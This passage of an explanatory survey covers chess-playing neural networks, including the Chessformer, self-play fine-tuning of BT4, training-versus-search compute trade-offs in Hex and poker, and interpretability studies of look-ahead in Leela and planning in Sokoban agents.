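In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe the Chessformer, a transformer designed for chess that grew out of their work on Leela's networks. It represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square. Each token contains the piece on that square in the current position and the previous seven, and a marker for repeated positions, so the network has the game history that the DeepMind models lack.

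The main change is in how the network represents distance. A transformer updates its representation of each square using information from the other squares, weighted by a score for each pair. Methods designed for text usually give nearby tokens more weight, but a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. Monroe and Chalmers gave each pair of squares its own learned vectors. With these, a small network predicted 59.3 per cent of moves correctly, up from 57.4 per cent with a standard encoding that only marks each square's own location. Doubling the size of the network raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

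The later paper *Chessformer* replaces these fixed vectors with Geometric Attention Bias. The network compresses the whole board into a short summary, then uses that to compute an adjustment to the score of every pair of squares. The links between squares can therefore change during the game. In one part of the network, they follow many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves in the endgame.

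Monroe and Chalmers report that their largest network matched DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model with 30 times less computation. Most of that factor comes from how the two players choose moves, rather than from the network's design. Their network uses one forward pass per move, while DeepMind's uses one for each legal move, which they count as 20. Per pass, their network needs only 1.7 times less computation. *Chessformer* gives a fuller comparison on the same basis, with the rating of DeepMind's largest model fixed at 2,299.

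| Network and output used | Elo | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value | 2,466 | 152 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2,096 | 12.5 |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2,168 | 249 |
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,044 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | 427 |

With the policy output, the Chessformer is 278 points stronger than a convolutional network of the same size and uses 40 per cent less computation. It is also 330 points stronger than DeepMind's smallest model, with about half the computation. These comparisons reflect differences in training data as well as design. DeepMind's models learned Stockfish's scores for positions taken from human games, while the Chessformer learned how a Leela search with 600 simulations distributed its visits.

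The cleanest measurement of the encoding's effect compares small networks with the same data and nearly the same computation. Geometric Attention Bias added 83 ± 18 points over the standard encoding, and a reduced version matched the standard network with about 60 per cent of the computation. Ruoss and colleagues describe the encoding in DeepMind's models as a learned encoding of each token's place. That is closer to the standard encoding in this test than to the one *Chessformer* criticizes those models for using, which weakens the link between opposite corners. The 83 points are therefore a reasonable first estimate of what the DeepMind models lost through their encoding, although the effect could differ in larger networks.

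Ruoss and colleagues suspected that labels explained why their best-move model was about 250 points weaker than the models that scored moves or positions. The Chessformer's policy, trained on the full distribution of visits, is only 92 points weaker than its value output. That fits their explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

A better network design has not closed the gap to search. Leela's T82 network with 400 simulations was rated 2,858 on a scale with the same anchor, about 480 points above the Chessformer's policy. Search also makes up for much of a weaker network's disadvantage. When Leela used each network to guide a search with equal thinking time, the Chessformer's lead over the convolutional network shrank from 278 points to between 105 and 112.

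### Why a search may be the wrong thing to imitate

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitation itself causes part of the remaining weakness, through the two mismatches described earlier in the targets and positions used to train BT4.

Visit shares are a noisy guide to the best move. In the invented search from the beginning, move A received a quarter of the visits even though it allowed a strong reply, so a network that imitates those visits learns to give a bad move a probability of 25 per cent. This does little harm if a search will check the move again, but it matters when the network's first choice is final and two moves are close. The best move may also depend on whether the program searches, because a sacrifice that wins only if every follow-up is exact can be right with search and wrong without it.

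The mismatch in positions, known in imitation learning as covariate shift, can compound. One mistake leads to positions that training hardly covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

Their self-play training without search relies on BT4's value output, which gives the expected score v of the player to move, from 0 to 1. After each move, the program compares the score before and after:

A = (1 − v(new position)) − v(old position)

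The new score is subtracted from 1 because it is the opponent's score. If the old position was worth 0.50 and the new one is worth 0.40 to the opponent, A is (1 − 0.40) − 0.50 = +0.10. Training makes moves with a positive A more likely and moves with a negative A less likely. At the end of a game, the real result replaces the estimate, so training rewards what works for this particular player in positions it reaches itself.

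Left alone, this procedure keeps strengthening whatever looks best at the moment until the network stops trying anything else. In a run with no safeguard, one sequence of four opening moves, two by each side, ended up with 99.9 per cent of the probability. The usual safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, good and bad. Miłosz and colleagues instead added a penalty for moving away from the original BT4:

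β · Σ p₀(a) log(p₀(a) / p(a))

where p₀ is the original network's probability for a move, p is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a move that had 30 per cent falls to 0.3 per cent, it adds 1.38 to the sum. If a move that had 0.3 per cent falls by the same factor, it adds only 0.014. The penalty therefore protects moves that the original search had found promising and ignores the rest. They also tried the penalty with p and p₀ exchanged, a form common in the training of language models.

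Training took 2,000 steps, each on one position from each of 1,024 parallel games, or about two million positions in total. All the self-play versions in the table also played less randomly once the result was no longer in doubt. The Elo changes have margins of error of 8 to 9 points.

| Version of BT4 | Puzzles solved (%) | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9 | 0 |
| Self-play, no safeguard | 94.1 | +10 |
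| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.9 | −6 |
| Self-play, new penalty | 94.9 | +12 |
| Self-play, exchanged penalty | 94.8 | +16 |
| Training on puzzle solutions only | 96.8 | −258 |

The largest gain, the 16.6 points mentioned earlier, came from using the new penalty without the adjustment for decided games, and that version scored only 52 per cent against the original in 1,000 games. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version once, so the order of the top few could easily change in a repeat. If the two mismatches weaken BT4 by hundreds of points, this training recovered very little of that. But the training was also extremely short compared with BT4's original training, so the small gain doesn't show that the mismatches are unimportant.

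The puzzle-trained version, which scored about 22 per cent against the original, illustrates the mismatch in positions. Puzzles always contain a winning tactic, but most positions in a game don't.

Longer tactics benefited most from self-play. The original BT4 solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three, 77.2 per cent of mates in four and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. With the new penalty, its accuracy on mates in four rose to 81.4 per cent. Longer puzzles are harder partly because they require more correct moves in a row, but their first moves also seem harder to find. If the position after a correct first move is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time.

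Miłosz and colleagues then examined the 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original BT4 chose a wrong move. The version trained with the new penalty found the right move in 1,595 of them, and its success depended heavily on how much probability the original had assigned to that move.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
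| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Most corrections promoted the move ranked second, and none promoted a move ranked sixth or lower. Self-play of this kind can reinforce only moves that the network tries, and it rarely tries a move to which it gives almost no probability. The penalty can't help either, because it preserves the network's original preferences, including the wrong ones. A tree search tries even unlikely moves if it runs long enough.

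BT4's value output contained some of the knowledge that its policy output lacked. In one puzzle, the solution was a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three. The policy output ranked the sacrifice third, but the value output scored the resulting position at 100 per cent, compared with at most 62 per cent after the alternatives. The network would have chosen the sacrifice if it had used one forward pass to evaluate the position after each candidate move.

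## How much training does it take to save a given amount of search?

A better-trained network needs less search to reach a given strength. To measure how much less, researchers have to train networks with different amounts of compute, let each one play with different amounts of search, and find which combinations are equally strong. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, the board game used in the first expert iteration experiments.

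### The exchange rate in Hex

Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, and games on small boards take little compute. Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. During training, each model searched 64 nodes per move. In the test games, the search ranged from 1 node to 512. With one node, a model evaluates only the current position, so it effectively plays from its policy output.

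The ratings have a fixed reference point that Go and chess ratings lack. Programs can play Hex perfectly on boards this small, so Jones set perfect play at zero points, which gives every weaker player a negative rating.

As training compute increased, the best rating achievable with 64 nodes per move stayed close to that of random play at first, then rose steadily and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, which gives the better-trained model an expected score of 95 per cent against the other. Doubling the compute added about 150 points, for an expected score of 70 per cent.

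On the 9×9 board, Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training compute let test-time compute fall by a factor of about 15 at equal strength, until the search was down to one node. Since 10^1.18 is about 15, multiplying training compute by k lets test-time compute fall by a factor of k^1.18. Ten times the training is worth 500 points, so ten times the search is worth about 425.

Cutting test-time compute by a factor of 64 takes 64^(1/1.18), or about 34, times as much training compute. Cutting it by a factor of 512, the whole range that Jones tested, takes about 200 times as much.

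These factors measure compute, not nodes. Extra training compute usually goes partly into a larger network, which needs more compute per node. If the new network needs four times as much per node, going from 64 nodes to one cuts search compute by a factor of 16, which at Jones's rate takes only about ten times the training. Counting nodes would overstate the saving as a factor of 64.

### When does extra training pay for itself?

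Let C be the cost of training the original network and I the cost of its search for one move, and suppose that people will ask it for N moves in total. Ten times the training costs an extra 9C. It reduces the cost of each move from I to I/15, which saves 14/15 of N · I. The extra training therefore pays only if

N · I > 9C ÷ (14/15) ≈ 9.6C

so the program has to use almost ten times as much compute in play as it used in training. The exact exchange rate hardly matters here. Even if the extra training made search completely free, the threshold would still be 9C.

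AlphaGo Zero's first training run searched about a billion moves, using 1,600 simulations for each. If training replaced search in Go at the same rate as in Hex, a run ten times as long would save as much compute as it added after nearly ten billion moves of play that would otherwise have used 1,600 simulations each.

Tenfold steps are a crude way to choose a budget, however. With k times the training, the total compute is kC + N · I / k^1.18, and setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the k that minimizes it. The table lists all compute as multiples of C.

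| Test-time compute planned | Cheapest increase in training | Cut in search | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.1 times | 3.8 times | 11 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 8.9 times | 13 times | 101 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 26 times | 46 times | 1,001 | 48 |

In each row, the plan that needs the least compute uses about 54 per cent of it for training and the rest for play. A program that will play a thousand times as much as it trained should therefore still do some search. Roberts, Cho and colleagues set up a joint optimization of this kind for language models in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

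### What changes near perfect play

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended Jones's experiment for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. (They also looked at techniques for language models.) In their data, strength follows an S-shaped curve in both training compute and search:

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M)

Here C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, E is a constant, and each σ has its own parameters in the formula

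σ(x) = a · [x₀ − x₁ + d₀ log(1 + e^((x − x₀)/d₀)) − d₁ log(1 + e^((x − x₁)/d₁))]

Epoch's page prints this formula with a bracket missing, and we take *a* to multiply everything. The curve is flat below x₀, climbs with slope *a* between x₀ and x₁, and is flat again above x₁. The two d's set how gradual the bends are.

Because the two terms add, the exchange rate between training and search at any point is the slope of the training curve divided by the slope of the search curve. In the middle of both curves the slopes are constant, so the rate is constant too, as Jones found. Near the top, the training curve flattens first, so each further tenfold increase in training adds fewer points and replaces less search.

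| Source and strength of play | Increase in training | Cut in search | Exchange rate per tenfold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, weak | 10 times | about 40 times | 40 |
| Jones, single rate | 10 times | about 15 times | 15 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, strong | 40 times | about 13 times | 5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, perfect | no trade | no trade | none |

Villalobos and Atkinson found that slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of test-time compute can be traded for 1 order of magnitude of training compute when play is weak, and 1.1 for 1.6 when play is strong. Jones's 15 lies between these two rates, as one would expect if a single straight line averages over a curve. The methods also differ, because Villalobos and Atkinson fitted only models whose network size followed one fixed rule, to keep changes in the number of nodes separate from changes in network size.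 When they let both vary, the range over which they could trade training for test-time compute was close to the sum of the two separate ranges.

With one fixed rule for network size, training can replace search only over a fairly short range. Counting only the part of the curve where the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1, they found that extra training could replace at most a factor of about 40 in test-time compute. The estimate above, that 200 times as much training could replace a factor of 512, may therefore be too optimistic.

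In the fit for Hex, more training alone stops helping at about −500 Elo, a rating at which a player would have an expected score of about 5 per cent against a perfect one. Beyond that, only searching more nodes brings the program closer to perfect play. At perfect play, one combination of training and search uses the least compute, and neither can be traded for the other. Training can therefore replace most of the search in a fairly good Hex player, but not in the best possible one.

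At high strength, extra training also saves less search for the compute it uses. Forty times the training uses an extra 39C of compute and saves about 92 per cent of the search, so it reduces total compute only if the planned test-time compute exceeds 42C.

The curve for search also flattens, so a poorly trained network gains little from more nodes beyond a certain point. This holds for searches of the size that Villalobos and Atkinson ran, but not for every size, since a search of the entire game tree would play perfectly with any network. Similarly, the ceiling on training applies to the networks in their data, and a different design might raise it. It is unclear where Go and chess programs are on these curves, because their distance from perfect play is unknown.

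### Other games and larger networks

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two other small games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn and try to line up five pieces. The agents used 300 simulations per move in both training and play.

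Neumann and Gros model a player's strength as proportional to C^α, where C is training compute and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ten times the compute adds 400α Elo points. They found an α of 0.55 for both games, or 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, and calculated about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data, or 520 points. They don't know why Hex is so different. The reason may be the game itself or the networks, since Neumann and Gros kept the number of layers fixed while Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

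A difference this large makes it risky to apply the Hex results to Go. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was 2,130 points weaker than the full program. If each tenfold increase in training improved the raw network by 500 points, closing that gap would take about 18,000 times the training. At 220 points per tenfold increase, it would take about 5 billion times. These figures, which are not forecasts, show how much the estimate depends on the gain per tenfold increase. Jones measured that gain in one game, and Neumann and Gros measured it in two others.

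Gains from search also vary between games. In Go, moving from no search to perhaps 20,000 simulations added about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in search. In chess, moving from the policy output to 400 simulations added only 220 to 270 points per tenfold increase for Leela and AlphaZero. The comparison is rough because draws compress the chess ratings.

Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size for a given training budget grew with roughly the 0.62 power of compute, so ten times the training compute called for a network about four times as large. But a larger network needs more compute to evaluate each node in the search. An engineer who only wants the strongest player after training would choose the larger network, while one who must also limit the compute or time spent on each move may prefer a smaller one. Neumann and Gros suggest this may be why the AlphaGo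 Zero and AlphaZero networks weren't larger. If their rule applied to Go and chess, which they don't claim to have established, those networks could have been up to a hundred times larger for the same training compute.

A further experiment with Connect Four compared networks of different sizes at equal test-time compute. All the networks were trained until they stopped improving. The larger ones then searched fewer nodes, so that every player did the same amount of arithmetic per move. The smallest networks searched up to a hundred times as many nodes as the largest. Larger networks still won, but only up to a certain size, beyond which the advantage disappeared. That size was larger when the players had more compute per move.

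When training is plentiful, a small searching program can often use its compute better on a larger network than on more nodes. The best player still searched, but Neumann and Gros left out every combination that allowed fewer than two nodes per move, so their experiment doesn't show how a very large network would have done without search.

More training compute doesn't always make a stronger player. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that agents for checkers and Oware, an African seed-capturing game, improved with network size at first and then became weaker. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did but predicted openings worse.

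This is a poor use of a network in a program that searches. Few moves are available in those endings, so even an unguided search could find the best one. The agents always used 300 simulations, so the results don't show how much more search would have made up for the weaker openings.

### One position or all of them

Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices over all the positions it may encounter.

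Doubling the search for one move takes far less compute than getting the same improvement from training. AlphaGo Zero's first run used about 1.6 trillion network evaluations. Doubling a search of 1,600 simulations adds 1,600 evaluations for that move. If the trade-off measured in Hex applied here, matching that improvement through training would take 1.8 times the original training compute, or about 1.3 trillion more evaluations.

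However, Jones's explanation doesn't account for the exchange rate between training and search. A program could prepare by searching every position in advance and storing the best move in a table. To replace a search 15 times as long, it would need exactly 15 times as much preparation, because it would have to search every position for 15 times as long. Jones's networks needed only 10 times the training to do the same. For the weak players in Epoch's data, 10 times the training replaced 40 times the search. Near perfect play, the networks needed 40 times the training to replace 13 times the search, while the table would need only 13 times the preparation.

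What a network learns in one position also helps it in similar ones, which may explain why it can beat the table at first. A beginner at Hex can improve in thousands of positions by learning one common pattern. Near perfect play, each remaining mistake may affect only a few positions, so training would have to correct them almost one at a time. The Hex curves fit this explanation, but neither Jones nor Villalobos and Atkinson tested it directly.

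The 2024 study gives some evidence that training and search work best in different positions. Neumann and Gros checked their networks' value estimates against a program that plays Connect Four perfectly. The estimates were most accurate in the positions that occur most often, mainly openings, which took the program longest to solve because so many continuations follow from them. The networks made larger errors in rarer positions, mostly later in the game, which the program solved much faster.

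Training therefore seems most useful when what the network learns applies to many games, as Jones's explanation implies, while search is most useful when the remaining game is short, even if the position is rare. Comparing the exchange rate between training and search on different board sizes would test this explanation further. A larger board has many more positions for training to cover, so if the explanation is right, replacing a given amount of search should take more training there. Jones's published rate covers only the 9×9 board.

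### The poker comparison

A much larger estimate of the benefit of search comes from poker. Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, developed poker programs with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015 their program Claudico lost to four professional players. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Noam Brown*), Brown recalled that the program had computed its strategy over months but did almost no computation during play, while the humans could spend minutes on a difficult decision. When the researchers added search, the benefit "dwarfed" what they had gained by enlarging the precomputed strategy.

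People often say that a few seconds of search in poker were worth as much as a model 100,000 times larger. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides, cites *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) as the source of the underlying chart. The methods in that paper were an important part of Libratus, the program that beat top professionals in two-player poker in 2017.

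Brown and Sandholm tested them on simplified forms of Texas hold'em. In the flop games, a player can face about 1.3 million card situations for each sequence of bets once the first three shared cards are on the table. In the turn game, with four shared cards, there are about 55 million. To make the strategy small enough to compute in advance, the program sorts these situations into buckets and plays every situation in a bucket the same way. The search starts when the shared cards appear and works out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

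The measure is exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against the player than against perfect play. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and lower is better. The last column uses the version of the search that generally did best.

| Game | Buckets | Prepared strategy only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
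| Small flop game | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop game | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, search with 200 buckets was almost as good as 30,000 buckets without search, so search replaced a nearly 150-fold increase in buckets. In the large flop game, it replaced an increase of about 100-fold. The factor appears to be much larger in the turn game, where search with 200 buckets was far better than 20,000 buckets without search.

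The factor gets near 100,000 only if we extend the trend in the turn game well beyond the measurements. Between 200 and 20,000 buckets, each tenfold increase reduced exploitability by about 29 per cent. If that continued, the prepared strategy would need about 36 million buckets to match the search, or 180,000 times as many as the search started with. But the game has only 55 million situations, and with a bucket for each of them the strategy should be nearly unexploitable. Exploitability must therefore start falling faster at some point before 55 million buckets, so the true factor could be much lower than 180,000. A factor of 100,000 is possible in this game, but the table shows only that it is above 100.

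Search could also make a program much easier to exploit. A simpler version of the search assumed that the opponent had followed the prepared strategy up to that point in the hand. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, because an opponent can take advantage of that assumption. In chess or Go, the best move depends only on the position and what can follow from it. In poker, it also depends on how the players would have acted with other cards they might have held, so a program can't safely solve the rest of a hand in isolation.

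None of these factors is an exchange rate in the sense used for Hex, because buckets measure the size of the prepared strategy rather than the compute spent on it, and the tables don't show how much compute the search used. The prepared strategy was also a table of probabilities rather than a neural network, and it could generalize only within its buckets. Search could therefore improve it more than it could improve a network that had already learned what similar hands have in common.

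## What does a network do in place of search, and where does it fail?

A precomputed poker strategy can only look up the bucket that a hand falls into, but a chess network has no such table and has to choose a move in one forward pass, even when the position is new. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with the h7 pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that plays the knight move could have arrived at it in three ways.

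The network may have stored this position, or one almost identical, with the answer. It may have learned a pattern, for instance that a knight sacrifice beside a cornered king is usually good when a rook can reach the open file, which would let it choose the move without calculating what follows. Or its layers may carry out some look-ahead, so that the rook's later move to h4 affects the choice of the knight move.

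If a network relies on recall, it should fail in positions unlike its training data. If it judges by patterns, its judgement should hold up in those positions as long as the patterns keep their meaning. If it looks ahead, some of its internal activity should represent the rook on h4, and altering that activity should change the chosen move. A network may well combine all three, and there is no sharp boundary between a very specific pattern and a short look-ahead.

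### Positions unlike the training data

Pure recall is the easiest of the three to rule out, since the DeepMind transformers solved most of their puzzles even though very few of the positions occurred in their training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network on kinds of position that its training data excluded. They removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as boards with three white queens, from the 528 million in ChessBench. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the rest to name Stockfish's best move. The network could choose illegal moves.

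| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of the familiar kind | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the excluded kind | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions of the familiar kind | 100 | 56.3 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Invented boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

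The network hardly lost anything on the unfamiliar puzzles. The low figure for starting positions overstates its weakness, because many opening moves are about equally good, and 89 per cent of its choices were among Stockfish's ten best. On the invented boards, however, what it had learned about the rules carried over much better than what it had learned about strategy. Nine in ten of its moves were legal, but it showed almost no ability to choose good ones.

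All four of the network's illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot legally move because it shields its own king. To see that such a move is illegal, a player has to consider what the opponent could capture next. There were 342 positions with a pinned piece, so the network usually handled pins correctly.

Whole games were harder for the network. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it finished third of six, about 105 points above the average of the five engines. In Fischer random chess it finished fifth, about 130 points below that average. If the engines play both games equally well, the unfamiliar starting positions made the network about 240 points weaker. On Lichess there was no such drop, and the network was rated 1,550 in ordinary chess and 1,571 in Fischer random. People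 also rely on openings they know, so shuffled starting positions probably weaken them too, whereas an engine searches the same way from any position.

The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and finished last. It may have done better as Black because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

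These results fit a network that has learned general patterns, though the strategic ones depend on the kinds of position that occur in training. Tests like these can't show whether the network also looks ahead, because they examine only its outputs.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first direct evidence of look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's T82 transformer, using only its policy output. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can test which squares matter at each layer.

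Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might suffice for them, and those that T82 failed. About 22,500 remained. In the next step, called activation patching, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that spoiled the solution but barely affected the smaller network's choice. They ran T82 on both versions, then ran it on the original again, this time replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability T82 gave the right move fell sharply, that square carried information the network needed.

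In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the important square in the middle layers is h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The same pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, replacing the numbers on the destination of the player's second move (the third in the line, counting both sides) reduced the odds of the right first move by a factor of 6.5 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most sensitive other square gave an average factor of only 1.7.

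Each layer of T82 has 24 attention heads, which are separate sets of weights between squares. One head late in the network often passes information from the destination of a later move (the rook's) to that of an earlier one (the knight's). Setting that head's weight between the two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, cut the odds of the right move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a very simple model that receives only the network's internal numbers, to predict the destination of the third move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used an untrained copy of T82.

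The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the chosen move. But the puzzles were selected to be hard ones that T82 solves, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent recaptures on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues showed look-ahead along one line of play in one kind of position, but did not test whether the network compares lines, as a search does.

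*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studied the newer BT4 network by replacing the contents of each layer with thousands of simpler units. Few units are active at once, and many have a meaning a chess player can recognize, such as "squares this bishop can reach". The paper then switched units off to see which ones a candidate move depended on. For a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, units for the rook's attack on h4 were active before either move had been played, and later units passed this information to g6.

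The same study compared the 100 units that most influenced the network's first-choice move with the 100 that most influenced its second choice. On average the two sets overlapped by 7 per cent, against 0.2 per cent for randomly chosen units. BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, using mostly separate units for each. MCTS uses each result to decide where to look next, and a single pass has little room for this.

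### How the length of a combination matters

A network that looks ahead within a fixed number of layers should find long combinations harder than short ones. *Tracing the Thought* tested BT4 without search on 20,000 puzzles for each length of forced mate except the longest, which had 5,000.

| Forced mate in | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved (%) | 99.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 70.7 |

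For mates in up to four moves, these results are within four percentage points of those Miłosz and colleagues reported for the same network. For mates in five, they reported 58.0 per cent, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The two studies may have used different puzzles or scored them differently, which could matter because finding only the first move is easier than finding the whole line.

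Accuracy declines steadily as combinations get longer, without a sudden drop at any length. Look-ahead may become less reliable with each step, or longer combinations may contain rarer patterns. The table is consistent with both explanations.

BT4 missed about 80 of the 20,000 mates in one. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would miss none, so BT4 doesn't reliably perform such a check.

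In one of these positions, White can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. Several experiments show that the network had much of the right information. When the researchers copied a unit for "squares this enemy rook defends" onto h7, to make the pawn there appear protected, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent. The obstacle was White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing it raised the probability to 91.7 per cent, and switching off the unit that detects it had nearly the same effect. According to the researchers, the g2 pawn made White's defence appear stable and pushed the network towards a cautious move.

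### Winning moves that the last layers reject

That position is one of a large class. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* looked for puzzles in which T82 finds the right move at an intermediate layer but ends up choosing another. The method switches off all layers after a given one and feeds that layer's result into the policy output, which gives a full set of move probabilities for that layer.

When each layer's output is played as a separate chess program, strength rises from the first layer to the last, but very unevenly. The rating was 993 after six layers, 1,082 after eleven, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 after all fifteen. The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so its corrections are right in most positions.

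In chess puzzles, a network's later layers can reject a correct solution that an earlier layer had ranked first. One study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution in 68 per cent. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

The network's 15 layers often rank different moves first, so some would favour the right move by chance. To test whether chance explained the forgotten puzzles, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them. They still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead just before the final layer's last processing step.

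The researchers suspected the cause was a learned preference for safe play, which helps in most games but misleads the network in puzzles. They tested this by adjusting the network's internal numbers, one layer before the end, to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, raising the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent.

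The nudge also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore lost solutions. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a push towards aggression may help whether or not the network has calculated the solution. The look-ahead experiments make it plausible that the network has done so in many cases, but they don't establish it for each puzzle.

The researchers separately tested whether the network's errors merely reflected the visit shares it was trained to predict. They ran the search that had produced T82's training targets on every forgotten puzzle, and the solution received 93 per cent of the visits on average. Had these positions occurred in training, the network would have received the right target, so its errors come from how it generalized from other positions.

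Here the network uses both pattern judgement and look-ahead, and the two give conflicting results. Its final output combines them, weighted by what worked in the positions of the training games.

### Networks that compute in several rounds

One forward pass allows only a fixed number of steps. Some networks avoid this limit by running their layers repeatedly, without an external search program.

Much of the work on what networks do in place of search uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which runs the same few layers several times per move and carries its internal state over to the next. It had no model of the game and no search procedure. It solved more of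 the harder levels when they made it wait a few extra steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activations of such a network. Simple probes could predict from these activations the direction in which the network would later push a box from each square, and editing them to represent a different route tended to make the network follow that route. *Path channels and plan extension kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail. Parts of the network's state represent movement in a particular direction, and each round of computation extends the planned paths by further squares. This is much closer to a search procedure than anything researchers have found in Leela, but it also uses test-time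 compute in the ordinary sense, because a longer plan takes more rounds.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffuSearch, a chess network built on a related principle. It predicts a whole continuation, then plays the first move. The input is the current position followed by blanks for the next four moves and the three positions between them. The network fills in all the blanks at once, keeps the entries to which it assigns the highest probability, and blanks out the rest to predict them again, for 20 rounds by default. Every entry can influence every other, so a prediction about the third move can change the first. The network was trained on continuations from Stockfish.

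The networks in the comparison had the same small design, with 8 layers in the main experiments. These are the results after training on positions from 100,000 games.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
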